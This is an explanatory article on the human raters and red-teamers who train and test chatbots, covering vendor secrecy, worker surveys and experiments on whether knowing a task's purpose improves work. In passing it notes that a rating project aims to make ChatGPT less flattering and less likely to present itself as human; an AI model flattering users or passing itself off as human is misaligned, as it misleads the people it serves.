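# How not seeing the results of their work affects AI raters and red-teamers

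## What raters and red-teamers do, and what they are told

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay many thousands of people to judge and attack those models. A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or data worker, reads a model's answers and records how good they are, or which of two is better. A red-teamer tries to make a model fail, for instance by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions. Developers use the attacks to find and fix faults, and use both ratings and attacks to change how the next version of the model behaves.

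Many raters and red-teamers see little of that change. They may not know whose model they are working on, and they seldom hear whether anything they wrote made a difference. Developers rely on their work when deciding how a model should answer and whether it is safe to release, so careless rating or half-hearted red-teaming could affect the product. It is hard to tell how much the missing information affects the quality of the work. Apparently no randomised trial has tested whether telling preference raters or red-teamers what their work changed affects how well they do later work. Most of the evidence comes from crowdsourcing experiments and interviews, and applying it to AI work takes some care.

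### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of what the user has asked before. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to the instruction guide, an excellent answer grasps the user's intent, helps accurately and sounds "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses the project to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human.

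When a contractor prefers answer A to answer B, the record of that choice is called a preference label, and another person may check it before it is passed on. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes the instructions for these reviewers, who are also contractors. Reviewers write feedback and look for signs that a rater has used a chatbot to do the task: repetitive wording, a certain style of punctuation, and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, told Cox that it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they have used AI. Vendors, the firms that sell this labour to AI developers, can also include golden questions, which look like ordinary work but have a known answer.

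The vendor sends the labels to the developer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have published about their methods, describes what happens next. The developer may filter the data, removing responses that are too long or break its policies, and then uses the rest to train a reward model or to adjust the chatbot directly. Chalkidis found that the companies were fairly open about how raters mark the answers but gave few details on how they choose the prompts, filter the data, or select and train the raters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which labels are used, and raters usually cannot either.

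A reward model is a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. In the standard method, the scores of two answers fix the probability that a rater would prefer A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

Engineers adjust the reward model to make the labels they have collected as probable as possible. Suppose it gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula then puts the chance that a rater prefers A at about 73%. A label in favour of B narrows the gap between the scores nearly three times as strongly as a label in favour of A widens it, because the adjustment is proportional to how improbable the model rated the label (0.73 for B, 0.27 for A). Unless the developer filters or weights the data, a label from someone who compared the answers for ten minutes counts as much as a random click.

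In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No human has to read these answers. By then, the rater's choice of A over B has been combined with many other labels, so nobody could easily tell the rater what effect it had. A developer could report the effect of a whole batch of labels instead.

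### From an attack to a fix

A red-team finding is easier to trace, because it is a single fault that somebody can try to reproduce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google contractors and employees, includes an account from a former worker for Outlier. Outlier is a platform for freelance experts that belongs to Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. For each task, the worker had two hours to keep probing the same model until it broke, and earned nothing if it didn't break in that time.

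When a red-teamer gets a model to fail, they submit the prompts, the bad answer and a note on what is wrong with it. Broadly, a reviewer then checks that the failure is real, and the developer's staff try to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and compare it with known faults. They can repair it by training the model on examples of the attack paired with safe answers, building a filter that blocks the attack, or changing the instructions the model receives in every conversation. Somebody should then try the attack again. Workers' accounts of paid red-teaming are detailed up to submission but include little about what happens afterwards, and a contractor's own view of the process also ends at roughly that point.

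In a related job, workers turn models' failures directly into training material. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than thirty data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge. Some of them wrote requests that a model cannot yet handle, known as stumpers. They then wrote a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains, and often the ideal answer as well. The failures are mostly gaps in ability, such as bad transit directions, and few are safety faults. But these workers are in much the same position, because they send the failure to the client and then receive another task.

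### What people still do in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of the judging. Chalkidis explained that developers increasingly write down their objectives, prompt a model to produce answers that follow them, and train on the contrast between those answers and answers produced without that guidance. The general name for such methods is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

People are still involved, though. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects have in some cases involved more than ten thousand contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Some of the work is judging tone and flattery in real conversations, as on Project Lily. Other work has shifted towards experts. Dzieza reported, in a passage reprinted by beSpacific, that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good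 work, because few fields outside programming have an automatic test of it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top rates of $150 an hour or more for these specialists. People also help build the automatic judges. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating tasks that were "literally about rating AI tasks".

This shift makes each human judgement matter more, because a developer can apply one expert's rubric to thousands of answers. A carelessly written rubric may well do more damage than a single careless rating.

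### Four things a worker may not know

Purpose information, meaning what a worker learns about why a task exists, can be missing even when the instructions are precise. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, recalled labelling aerial photographs of tyre tracks and footpaths in an unnamed desert. The photographs showed irregular border crossings, but nobody told the worker this or explained how the labels would be used. The worker was left thinking about the people who had made the tracks. Another Mechanical Turk worker, who had labelled satellite images, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of wanting to "see the end product and know it's not something horrible".

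Use information covers which client, model or step of training receives the work. Code names and secrecy agreements affect this kind of information most directly. The clearest case in Dzieza's article is that of Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who took a job with Mercor. She joined a project on which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred only to "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

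Katya still enjoyed the work. She had fun with the models and thought the pay was very good. What upset her was the sudden loss of income. Her case shows how little workers can be told, but it is poor evidence that being told so little reduces motivation by itself.

Workers who discover the client are not allowed to tell others, even colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement that Dzieza saw, they could describe their work only in broad terms, such as providing expertise to improve models for a top AI lab. Some are so afraid of a breach that they invent code names for the code names, calling a project named Raven "Poe" when they discuss it online. In De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha Undercover als human feedback trainer van ChatGPT* (2025), a reporter working undercover at Outlier learned from the introductory lessons that trainers must not talk about the job even with a partner.

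Subcontracting distances raters from the AI labs even when no contract clause requires it. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, hires some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. According to one estimate in The Nation (2025), as many as 12,000 people worked on Google's AI through seven to ten contractors. A message from a Google engineer to a rater would have to pass through one or two of these companies, each with its own managers. Often the vendor has no information to pass on. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that the labs withhold information from the vendors, so the vendors "inevitably" do the same to their workers.

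The concealment is only partial. An Outlier rater told Nieman Lab that she reviews anonymised chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT, so she can tell whose product she is judging. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for the vendor Telus, knows that Google is comparing two versions of its search algorithm. But a rater who recognises the product may not know whether a given rating will train a reward model, test a finished system or go unused.

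The main obstacle to quality feedback, meaning what workers learn about how well they did a piece of work, is the fight against cheating. The instructions that Cox published forbid reviewers to tell a rater why they suspect the use of AI, so an honest rater under suspicion doesn't learn what to change. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform never explains suspensions. Workers on the platform of Surge AI, another large vendor, often learn that they have lost the job when they log in and find no tasks. One of them, a divinity graduate who had been training voice models, told Dzieza he had wondered whether the quality of his work had slipped and knew he would never find out.

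Workers can also fail to get ordinary mistakes in reviews corrected. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked down their work. Managers advised the worker to raise their average by doing more good tasks, because a proper appeal would take too much effort.

Outcome feedback is what workers learn about the effects of their work, such as a fault that the developer fixed. Someone usually learns of these effects, even when the workers don't. Dzieza describes a typical cycle in which a lab notices that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor. Chemists work until there is enough for a batch, and then the job stops while the lab sees how the data affects the model. The lab may then change the instructions, order something else or end the contract. The chemists see only a pause, a new guideline or an empty dashboard.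 An empty dashboard could mean that the data worked so well that the lab needs no more, that the data failed, or that a rival vendor made a cheaper offer.

### How common this is

The Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed American data workers about their working conditions. Between April and July 2025, they gathered 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents on Zoom for about an hour each. They piloted the questionnaire with AWU-CWA members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and half had been with their employer for a year or less.

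Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing, while 50% called the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker at the staffing firm Digitive did not know what the metrics were for and could not get a clear answer about what the company was collecting. Only 15% of respondents found their training highly effective, and 36% found it not effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters were required to be 97% accurate, measured against guidelines that did not cover the range of answers they saw each day.

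Of the respondents, 69% also had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on each week for this reason. One Telus worker gave the example of having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, where anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. This rule works much like a piece rate, a fixed payment for each finished item, and gives people a reason to hurry however much they know about the purpose of the work. Unclear metrics and short deadlines occur in the same jobs, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

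The organisers state that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". In the detailed answers, 20% said they receive such tasks several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. One unfamiliar task a month is a small problem for a rater who handles dozens of items a day. The organisers also describe a suspension rate of 31% as "nearly a quarter", so small differences between their percentages should carry little weight.

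The researchers published no count of how many respondents knew the client, purpose or results of their work. Their figures cover feedback on quality, and their only evidence on purpose, use and outcomes comes from the interviews.

Respondents also selected themselves. TechEquity and AWU-CWA told people in the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that taking part was voluntary and that the results would support efforts to build worker power. Raters with grievances were probably more likely to answer, although fear of breaking a secrecy agreement may have kept some of the worst-treated away. The 14% is a share of respondents, and the corresponding share of all raters is unknown.

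Press interviews have the same weakness, with smaller numbers. The Guardian's September 2025 investigation of Google's raters comes closest to addressing what workers know. The extract reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, opens with a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter had approached about a vaguely titled writing job. Ten of Google's AI trainers complained to the newspaper of working in silos and of ever tighter deadlines, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* quotes one rater who had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". She added that raters typically get as little information as possible, or else guidelines that change too fast to apply consistently.

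*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story that Dawn ran in October, quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who labels data for five platforms at between 5 and 25 US cents a task. She said labellers are "like ghosts" because the public does not know they exist. This is a different problem from labellers not knowing what their labels do, though outsourcing to many small firms plausibly contributes to both. Scale AI responded that it always warns workers before sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time. Such warnings prepare workers for unpleasant content but do not explain why it is needed.

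Internal documents are stronger evidence of policy. If a reviewer's manual for a large project forbids explanations, that policy exists, whether or not the person who leaked the manual was typical. The contracts and instructions that Dzieza, Cox and the Dutch reporter describe leave little doubt that AI companies and their vendors deliberately restrict information. But nobody has measured how many raters end up knowing nothing.

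### Why the companies keep quiet

AI developers rarely explain their secrecy in public, but the most obvious reason is commercial rivalry. Chalkidis noted that companies may treat preference data as intellectual property that gives them a competitive edge. A rival who learned what kind of expert a lab was hiring could also guess where its model was weak. Vendors compete for the same few large clients, so they have their own reasons not to name them.

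According to the instructions to reviewers, explaining suspicions outright would make it easier for raters to hide what reviewers look for. Pawloski had heard a similar defence from Mechanical Turk, that openness about suspensions would help scammers. She thought it unfair to punish honest workers to catch dishonest ones. But the worry has a basis: two of Cox's sources said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and a contractor who worked on model training for several companies admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

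Other reasons for secrecy are easy to infer, though the companies did not give them to these reporters. Raters on Project Lily read real conversations, some with personal details that OpenAI's automatic filter has missed, so users benefit if raters keep what they read confidential. A rater who knew which of two answers came from the client's new model might also favor it. Sometimes the lab has not yet decided what data it needs, so it has nothing to tell raters.

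Critics see less innocent motives. In AI Now Institute's *America already has an AI underclass*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni argued that admitting the extent of human labour would undermine the marketable illusion of an intelligent machine. In Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), Catherine Bracy of TechEquity described layers of outsourcing as an attempt to pass liability to others. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that silence gives the labs pricing power, since raters cannot demand what they are worth without being able to prove what they have done.

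These motives can all apply at once, but they justify withholding different information. Rivalry is a reason to hide a client's name, but it hardly explains why a vendor would not tell a rater what was wrong with a rejected rating. Fear of cheating is a reason to hide golden questions and the signs that reviewers look for, but not the purpose of the task. Neither is a reason not to tell a red-teamer that the developer has fixed a fault, provided the developer is not named. Sharing this does carry a risk, because a red-teamer who hears which reports led to a fix can work out which attacks still succeed.

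## Does knowing the purpose make people work more carefully?

Telling raters why a task exists might persuade more people to take the job (participation), get each of them to complete more items (quantity) or lead them to look harder at each item (accuracy). These can change independently, and even in opposite directions, so whether the explanation helps depends on which one the vendor wants to improve. A developer can usually buy more preference labels but can't easily buy careful reading, so it should probably care most about accuracy. Most of the experimental evidence, however, concerns quantity.

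### Lego figures and letter sheets

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid students to do dull tasks and observed how soon they gave up. They counted work as meaningful if somebody recognised it or if it had a purpose. Acknowledging the finished work was enough to count as recognition, even without praise or reward. Work had a purpose if workers could connect it to some objective, even one they didn't care about.

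In the paper's Lego experiment, 40 male Harvard undergraduates assembled Bionicles, figures of 40 pieces each. They earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, and before each figure they could stop and collect their money. For half of the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers named this second condition after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever.

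Students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, and those in the Sisyphus condition built 7.2. The median student stopped when the pay fell to $1.40 in the Sisyphus condition and $1.01 in the other, so students needed about 40% more pay to continue when the work was pointless. Among students whose figures were left intact, the fast builders made many more than the slow ones. This relationship was weak in the Sisyphus condition, as if even those who were good at the task had stopped caring that they could earn money quickly.

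The same researchers gave 104 MIT students sheets of random letters and asked them to find ten instances of two s's in a row on each sheet. The first sheet paid 55 cents and each later one paid 5 cents less. The first group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. The experimenter put the second group's sheets on a tall pile without looking at them. The third group watched their sheets go straight into a shredder. The groups completed an average of 9.0, 6.8 and 6.3 sheets, respectively. Nearly half of the first group kept working until the pay had fallen to zero.

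Putting people's work on a pile and ignoring it reduced their output about as much as shredding it in front of them, and the small difference could have been due to chance. This is discouraging for anyone who never sees what happens to their ratings.

Strictly speaking, though, neither experiment tested purpose information. All the students knew that they were taking part in research, and nobody explained its aims better to one group than to another. The groups differed in whether someone looked at the work and whether it survived. The outcome was also quantity. There is only one way to put a Bionicle together, so nobody could build a careless one that counted. The letter sheets offer a faint clue about accuracy: Ariely and colleagues looked for cheating afterwards and found none among the students whose sheets had gone on the pile, although those students knew that nobody would look. They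 stopped sooner, but they did not start cutting corners. (The shredder had destroyed the evidence for the third group.)

### Marking tumour cells

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested the idea on Mechanical Turk, where the work is much closer to rating, and added a proper measure of accuracy. They posted an image-labelling job that looked like any other on the site. The 2,471 people who took part (1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India) did not know it was an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells, and workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of every one, which took about five minutes per image. The first image paid 10 cents, and the pay fell by a cent with each image until it reached 2 cents. Workers could then continue at that rate for as long as they liked.

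Everyone had to sit through an instructional video and pass a quiz, both unpaid, before labelling anything. The researchers randomly divided the workers between three versions:

- The purpose group learned that scientists had more medical images than they could label and needed help finding cancerous tumour cells. The researchers also thanked these workers for taking part.
- The no-context group learned only how to mark "objects of interest".
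- The discard group received the same bare instructions, plus a warning that nobody would record their labels. They could leave at that point, and those who stayed had to acknowledge the warning again in the quiz.

In the purpose group, 80.6% of people labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% in the no-context group and 72.3% in the discard group. The difference between the purpose and no-context groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference between the discard and no-context groups is borderline.

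Purpose had a larger effect on quantity. The share of people who labelled five or more images was 45.6% in the purpose group, 37.1% in the no-context group and 34.3% in the discard group. Explaining the purpose raised the share by nearly a quarter, while telling people the work was useless did not reliably lower it. Combining participation with the average number of images labelled gives a similar increase, from about 466 images per hundred people who accepted the job in the no-context group to about 574 in the purpose group.

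The pattern was reversed for accuracy, which Chandler and Kapelner measured as the share of cells that workers clicked within two pixels of the true centre. Telling people the purpose raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance. Telling them that their work would be discarded lowered it by 7.2 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The effect of purpose may have differed by country. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points among Americans, a borderline result, and fell by 3.1 points among Indians, which could easily be noise.

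A result of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small one. The margin of error around the 0.7-point gain runs from a loss of roughly 2.6 points to a gain of roughly 4. The 0.7 and 7.2 figures also weight every image equally, so people who labelled dozens of images dominate them. If every worker counts equally instead, average accuracy was 67.6% in the purpose group, 65.1% in the no-context group and 61.4% in the discard group. The purpose group was then 2.5 points above the no-context group, and the discard group only 3.7 points below it. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that chance would seldom produce either gap.

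One possible explanation is that knowing the purpose made the typical worker slightly more careful but also led to more long sessions, in which accuracy was lower. Workers who had already labelled more than ten images were 14 points less accurate. But when Chandler and Kapelner adjusted for the number of images, the benefit of knowing the purpose was still only 1.4 points and within the margin of error, so this explanation is far from certain. In any case, a developer would care more about the count by image, because training normally gives each label the same weight, whoever made it.

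Most raters resemble the no-context group. They get instructions and pay and hear little about why the task exists, but nobody tells them that their work will be discarded. The effect of a vendor explaining a task's purpose is therefore best estimated by comparing the no-context group with the purpose group. In that comparison, the gain in quantity is clear, but the gain in accuracy is small and doubtful. The seven-point loss of accuracy comes from the discard group, so it isn't evidence that failing to tell raters the purpose makes them careless.

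The comparison has two further weaknesses. The purpose group received thanks as well as an explanation, so some of its extra output may be due to recognition. Some people in the no-context group also worked out what they were looking at. One commented that they had assumed the objects were cells, which made the task "kind of interesting". Guesses like this narrow the difference in what the two groups knew, so a full explanation may do more for people who have no idea of the purpose than this comparison shows. Raters guess too, like the Outlier worker who could tell from the chats whose product she was judging.

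### Why did the discard group do worse?

Workers in the discard group learned both that their labels were useless and that nobody would check them. Chandler and Kapelner favoured the second as the explanation, since workers have little reason to click carefully if nobody will look. The answers to their follow-up questions also give some reason to doubt that pointlessness was to blame. After the job, workers rated how meaningful it had been on a five-point scale. The average was 3.44 in the discard group, 3.54 in the no-context group and 4.37 in the purpose group. The discard group did not give significantly lower ratings for purpose, enjoyment, accomplishment or recognition either. If these workers felt that their work was futile, they didn't report it. But only those who finished the job answered the questions, and the ones who minded most may have left.

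Dropout could also have distorted the accuracy figures. Chandler and Kapelner presumed that the people who left would have done sloppy work, in which case the true harm was greater than it looks. But it could equally be that pointless tasks put off conscientious workers the most, and that their departure left a more careless group.

But this could explain at most about half of the 3.7-point gap between the average workers in the two groups, even if all the extra people who left would have marked every cell perfectly.

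A later experiment tested the other explanation, the lack of checks. In *How (not) to motivate online workers*, Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk to type out fragments of an ancient Latin text for ten minutes. They paid a fixed fee and, in some groups, a small bonus per fragment. They told another 400 workers that they would pay the bonus without looking for typing errors and would approve everyone automatically, so careless typing would not reduce their pay. These workers typed as much as the others and made no more mistakes.

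So removing the checks does not always make people careless, which makes it somewhat more likely that the cell markers did worse partly because they thought their work was futile. But the two jobs are quite different. Fest and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% on past tasks, and these workers had a typing error rate of about 2% whatever the researchers told them. Marking the centre of a cell to within two pixels takes extra effort on every click, and accuracy had much more room to fall. To separate the two causes, an experiment would need to tell workers that their labels were useless but that someone would still check them, and neither experiment did this.

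There is better evidence that futility reduces effort in general. *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* used a project's unexpected cancellation to study existing employees. Some learned that a job they had already done had become meaningless, and their effort on the next job fell sharply. Raters see projects cancelled too, as Katya did at Mercor, but they seldom hear what happened to their finished work. If nobody used it, telling them could do more harm than saying nothing.

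### Two experiments in which accuracy rose

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2021), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, first presented in 2011, started from the observation that higher pay tends to make crowdworkers more willing to accept a task, or quicker to finish it, without improving the quality of their work. They suspected that a reason to care, such as presenting the task as a way of helping others, might do so. They varied both pay and this intrinsic motivation in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, and the intrinsic motivation did improve quality. The two also reinforced each other, contrary to an older worry that payment "crowds out" people's own reasons for doing something well.

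This result conflicts with the weak effect Chandler and Kapelner found among workers who marked cells, although both teams recruited from the same marketplace. It is the best evidence that a good cause can make paid online workers more accurate, but it is not enough on its own to support a firm conclusion.

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, found a gain in accuracy among unpaid volunteers. They emailed three random groups of 1,100 members of Zooniverse, a website where the public helps scientists classify images. Every email invited members to classify photographs of East African rangeland by answering six questions, such as whether a picture showed trees, shrubs or animals. One version had an extra sentence about the outcome, telling members that their contributions would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms. Another had an extra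 sentence about the labour, telling them that they would save the researchers from hiring student assistants. The project pages repeated these messages.

About the same number of people responded to each version, 197 in all. Those who had read about the outcome got every question about an image right 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group, who had read neither sentence. They also classified significantly fewer images. Those who had read the sentence about labour were right 45% of the time, though that gain could be due to chance, and they classified less than half as many images as the control group. After Lyons and Zhang weighted the images by quality, the amount of useful work did not differ significantly among the three groups.

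A gain of 14 points from a sentence or two is large, and this is the only one of these experiments in which the stated purpose involved machine learning. But only about 6% of the people invited took part, and Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the extra sentence made volunteers more careful or attracted more careful volunteers. Their survey of participants gives some support to the second explanation, since the groups differed in scientific experience and in how much time they usually gave to Zooniverse. The distinction might not matter to a vendor recruiting from a large pool, which would get better work either way, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to improve the work of the raters it already has.

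The volunteers did fewer images more accurately, while the cell markers did more images about as accurately as before. Pay may explain the difference. People who are paid per image and become keener on the job can earn more by doing more images, whereas volunteers have no such reason to work faster. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and wording, but it would be easy to test by giving workers the same explanation of the work's purpose under two kinds of pay.

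### Purpose compared with money, awards and inspiring messages

Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014), in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, compared purpose with other ways of motivating people. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to spend two hours typing paper questionnaires into a database for a fixed 50 yuan, about $8. An assistant told some students that researchers urgently needed the data. The assistant told others that somebody had already entered the data but one researcher insisted on having it done again, and acted as though this was a waste of time. Within each group, some students also earned 1 yuan per questionnaire, and some competed for a smiley badge that the assistant would present to the hardest worker.

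Students who thought the job was pointless and had no other incentive entered 1,598 answers on average. Believing that the data mattered raised this by 15%, payment per questionnaire raised it by 9%, and the chance of a badge raised it by 18%. Purpose and payment did not seem to weaken each other's effect, but the chance of a badge made practically no difference to students who already believed that the job was important. Kosfeld and colleagues took this as a sign that purpose and the badge satisfy the same wish, to think well of oneself or to have others do so.

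This appears to strongly support explaining the purpose of a task, as Kosfeld and colleagues recommend managers do more often, but the study had no group that was told nothing about the purpose. The 15% is the difference between students told the job was important and students told it was pointless, and a rater who is told nothing would presumably fall somewhere in between. Accuracy did not differ between the groups, but it had little room to, because two thirds of the students made mistakes in fewer than 1% of their entries and copying answers from paper to screen requires little judgement. The extra payment was also small, adding perhaps 12 yuan to a guaranteed 50, whereas many raters depend much more heavily on payment per item.

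Trying to motivate people can also backfire. In their main Latin experiment, Fest and colleagues showed some of the 2,700 workers a message before they started, saying how happy the employer was to have them and how impressive their approval rate was. These workers typed 1.2 fewer fragments, out of about 22, than those who saw no message. A 1-cent bonus per fragment raised output by about 6%, and a 5-cent bonus did no better.

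Fest and colleagues then gave 1,800 other workers a job with a real purpose, transcribing letters from the archives of the Frick Collection, an art museum in New York, so that researchers and the public could search them. All the workers learned this purpose, but the style of the message varied. Some read a plain explanation. Others read a more inspiring message that compared the fragments to puzzle pieces and told workers they could bring history to life. The inspiring message lowered output by 1.7 fragments compared with the plain one. When it also included a target of 34 fragments and an assurance that workers could reach that target, output rose by 2 fragments, to about 31. The target had no effect without the inspiring language. None of the messages changed the error rate.

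These results do not show whether telling workers the purpose helps, since every group was told. But they suggest that once workers know the purpose, making it sound grander is risky. A vendor that tells raters they are shaping the future of humanity but gives them five minutes per task might well get less from them than one that explains in two sentences what the ratings are for.

Banuri, Danková and Keefer (2024), in *An Experimental Test of Gaming Incentives*, looked at who responds to being given a reason to work. They asked 362 students at the University of East Anglia to decode numbers into words in two-minute rounds. Students on a fixed wage could leave at any time after a compulsory first round, and they stayed for 0.88 more rounds on average. For some of them, the decoded words filled the gaps in a short fable. These students stayed for 1.70 more rounds, a borderline result. The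 increase came mainly from students who had found decoding dull. The story made no clear difference for those who enjoyed the task.

The fable was not the task's real purpose, so this is only evidence about having some reason to continue. If the pattern holds for raters, an explanation would help people on tedious projects most and do little for someone like Katya, who had fun with the models without knowing whose they were. Pay mattered far more than the story. Students paid per word stayed for 10.45 extra rounds, compared with 10.38 when the story, points, badges and a leaderboard were added. But many students paid per word reached the maximum of 13 extra rounds, which left little room for improvement. Banuri and colleagues could not show statistically that the game features worked less well with payment per word than with a fixed wage.

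### From cells and typing to preference labels

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers from a language model. In most of them a mistake was easy to define, because a cell has a centre and a Latin fragment has a correct spelling. A rater comparing two long answers about tax law can be careless in less visible ways, such as skimming, trusting the more confident tone or not looking anything up. Extra care could help much more here than in typing, so the lack of an effect in the typing experiments is weak evidence about raters. The tumour-cell experiment is better evidence, because the workers had plenty of room to improve and barely did.

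The purposes were also attractive, since most people would like to help cancer researchers or preserve old letters. Fewer will be moved to hear that they are making a commercial chatbot sound warmer, and some might object. The Mechanical Turk worker who hoped that the satellite images were for "not something horrible" might not have liked the answer. Nobody in these experiments learned of a purpose they were likely to disapprove of, so the experiments didn't measure how much worse people would work after learning of one, or how many would leave.

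Knowing the purpose may also help workers decide which label to give, apart from any effect on motivation. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers what else they would like to know when a task involves judging sentiment or giving subjective ratings. The most common answer was the purpose of the question, which 69.1% chose. Half wanted more context, and 34.9% wanted to know which platform would use the labels. Workers often found these tasks confusing, and knowing what a label is for can settle what it should be. This may turn out to be the more important benefit for preference labels, which require interpretation that clicking on cells does not. However, the survey measured only what workers want, not whether they label better when they get it.

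Red-teamers resemble the people in these experiments even less than raters do. Their work is an open-ended search, and they may find a fault by trying one more approach after twenty failures. Knowing the purpose improved persistence more reliably than anything else, so an explanation could plausibly help red-teamers more than raters, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Most of the experiments were also short, lasting between ten minutes and two hours, whereas a rater may do the same kind of task for months. Chandler and Kapelner warned against applying their results to long-term jobs. The effect of the explanation could wear off after a week, or it could grow as the novelty of the task fades. Studies of longer jobs, including the field experiments with fundraisers in *The significance of task significance* (2008), generally show workers who has benefited from their work, which is a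 stronger treatment than a line in the instructions.

As of late 2026, no meta-analysis appears to have pooled experiments on telling people the purpose of their work and reported accuracy separately from quantity. No large study seems to have repeated the tumour-cell experiment with AI raters either. The table therefore lists individual results. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Comparison | Participation | Quantity | Accuracy |
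|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, Lego | Figures kept or taken apart | – | 10.6 or 7.2 figures | – |
| Ariely and colleagues, letter sheets | Work acknowledged or ignored | – | 9.0 or 6.8 sheets | No cheating in either group |
| Chandler and Kapelner | Purpose or no context | 80.6% or 76.2% | 45.6% or 37.1% labelled five or more images | Up 0.7 points, not significant |
| Chandler and Kapelner | Discarded or no context | 72.3% or 76.2%, borderline | 34.3% or 37.1% labelled five or more images, not significant | Down 7.2 points |
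| Rogstadius and colleagues | Stronger or weaker intrinsic motive | – | – | Improved |
| Lyons and Zhang | Outcome stated or not, unpaid volunteers | About equal | Fewer images when stated | 49% or 35% |
| Kosfeld and colleagues | Important or pointless | – | 1,844 or 1,598 answers | No difference, errors rare |
| Fest and colleagues | Inspiring or plain message, no target | – | Down 1.7 fragments | No difference |
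| Fest and colleagues | Inspiring message with target, or plain message | – | Up 2 fragments | No difference |
| Banuri and colleagues | Story or no story, fixed wage | – | 1.70 or 0.88 extra rounds, borderline | – |

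## Pay per item when careful work is hard to see

Even a rater who cares about the purpose of a task may rush it if careful work pays badly. Vendors can easily count finished ratings, but they can't easily tell how closely a rater read the answers. When pay depends on the count, a careless label is poor evidence that the rater has lost interest in the work, because the rater may have rushed out of a need for money.

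### Rewarding what can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. Earlier economic models had treated a job as a single task. In those models, tying pay to output made people work harder, and the main drawback was that workers bore the risk of bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks, or of one task with several aspects. A factory worker, for example, should make a lot of parts and make them well. If the factory can count the parts but can't easily judge their quality, paying per part may get it more parts of lower quality.

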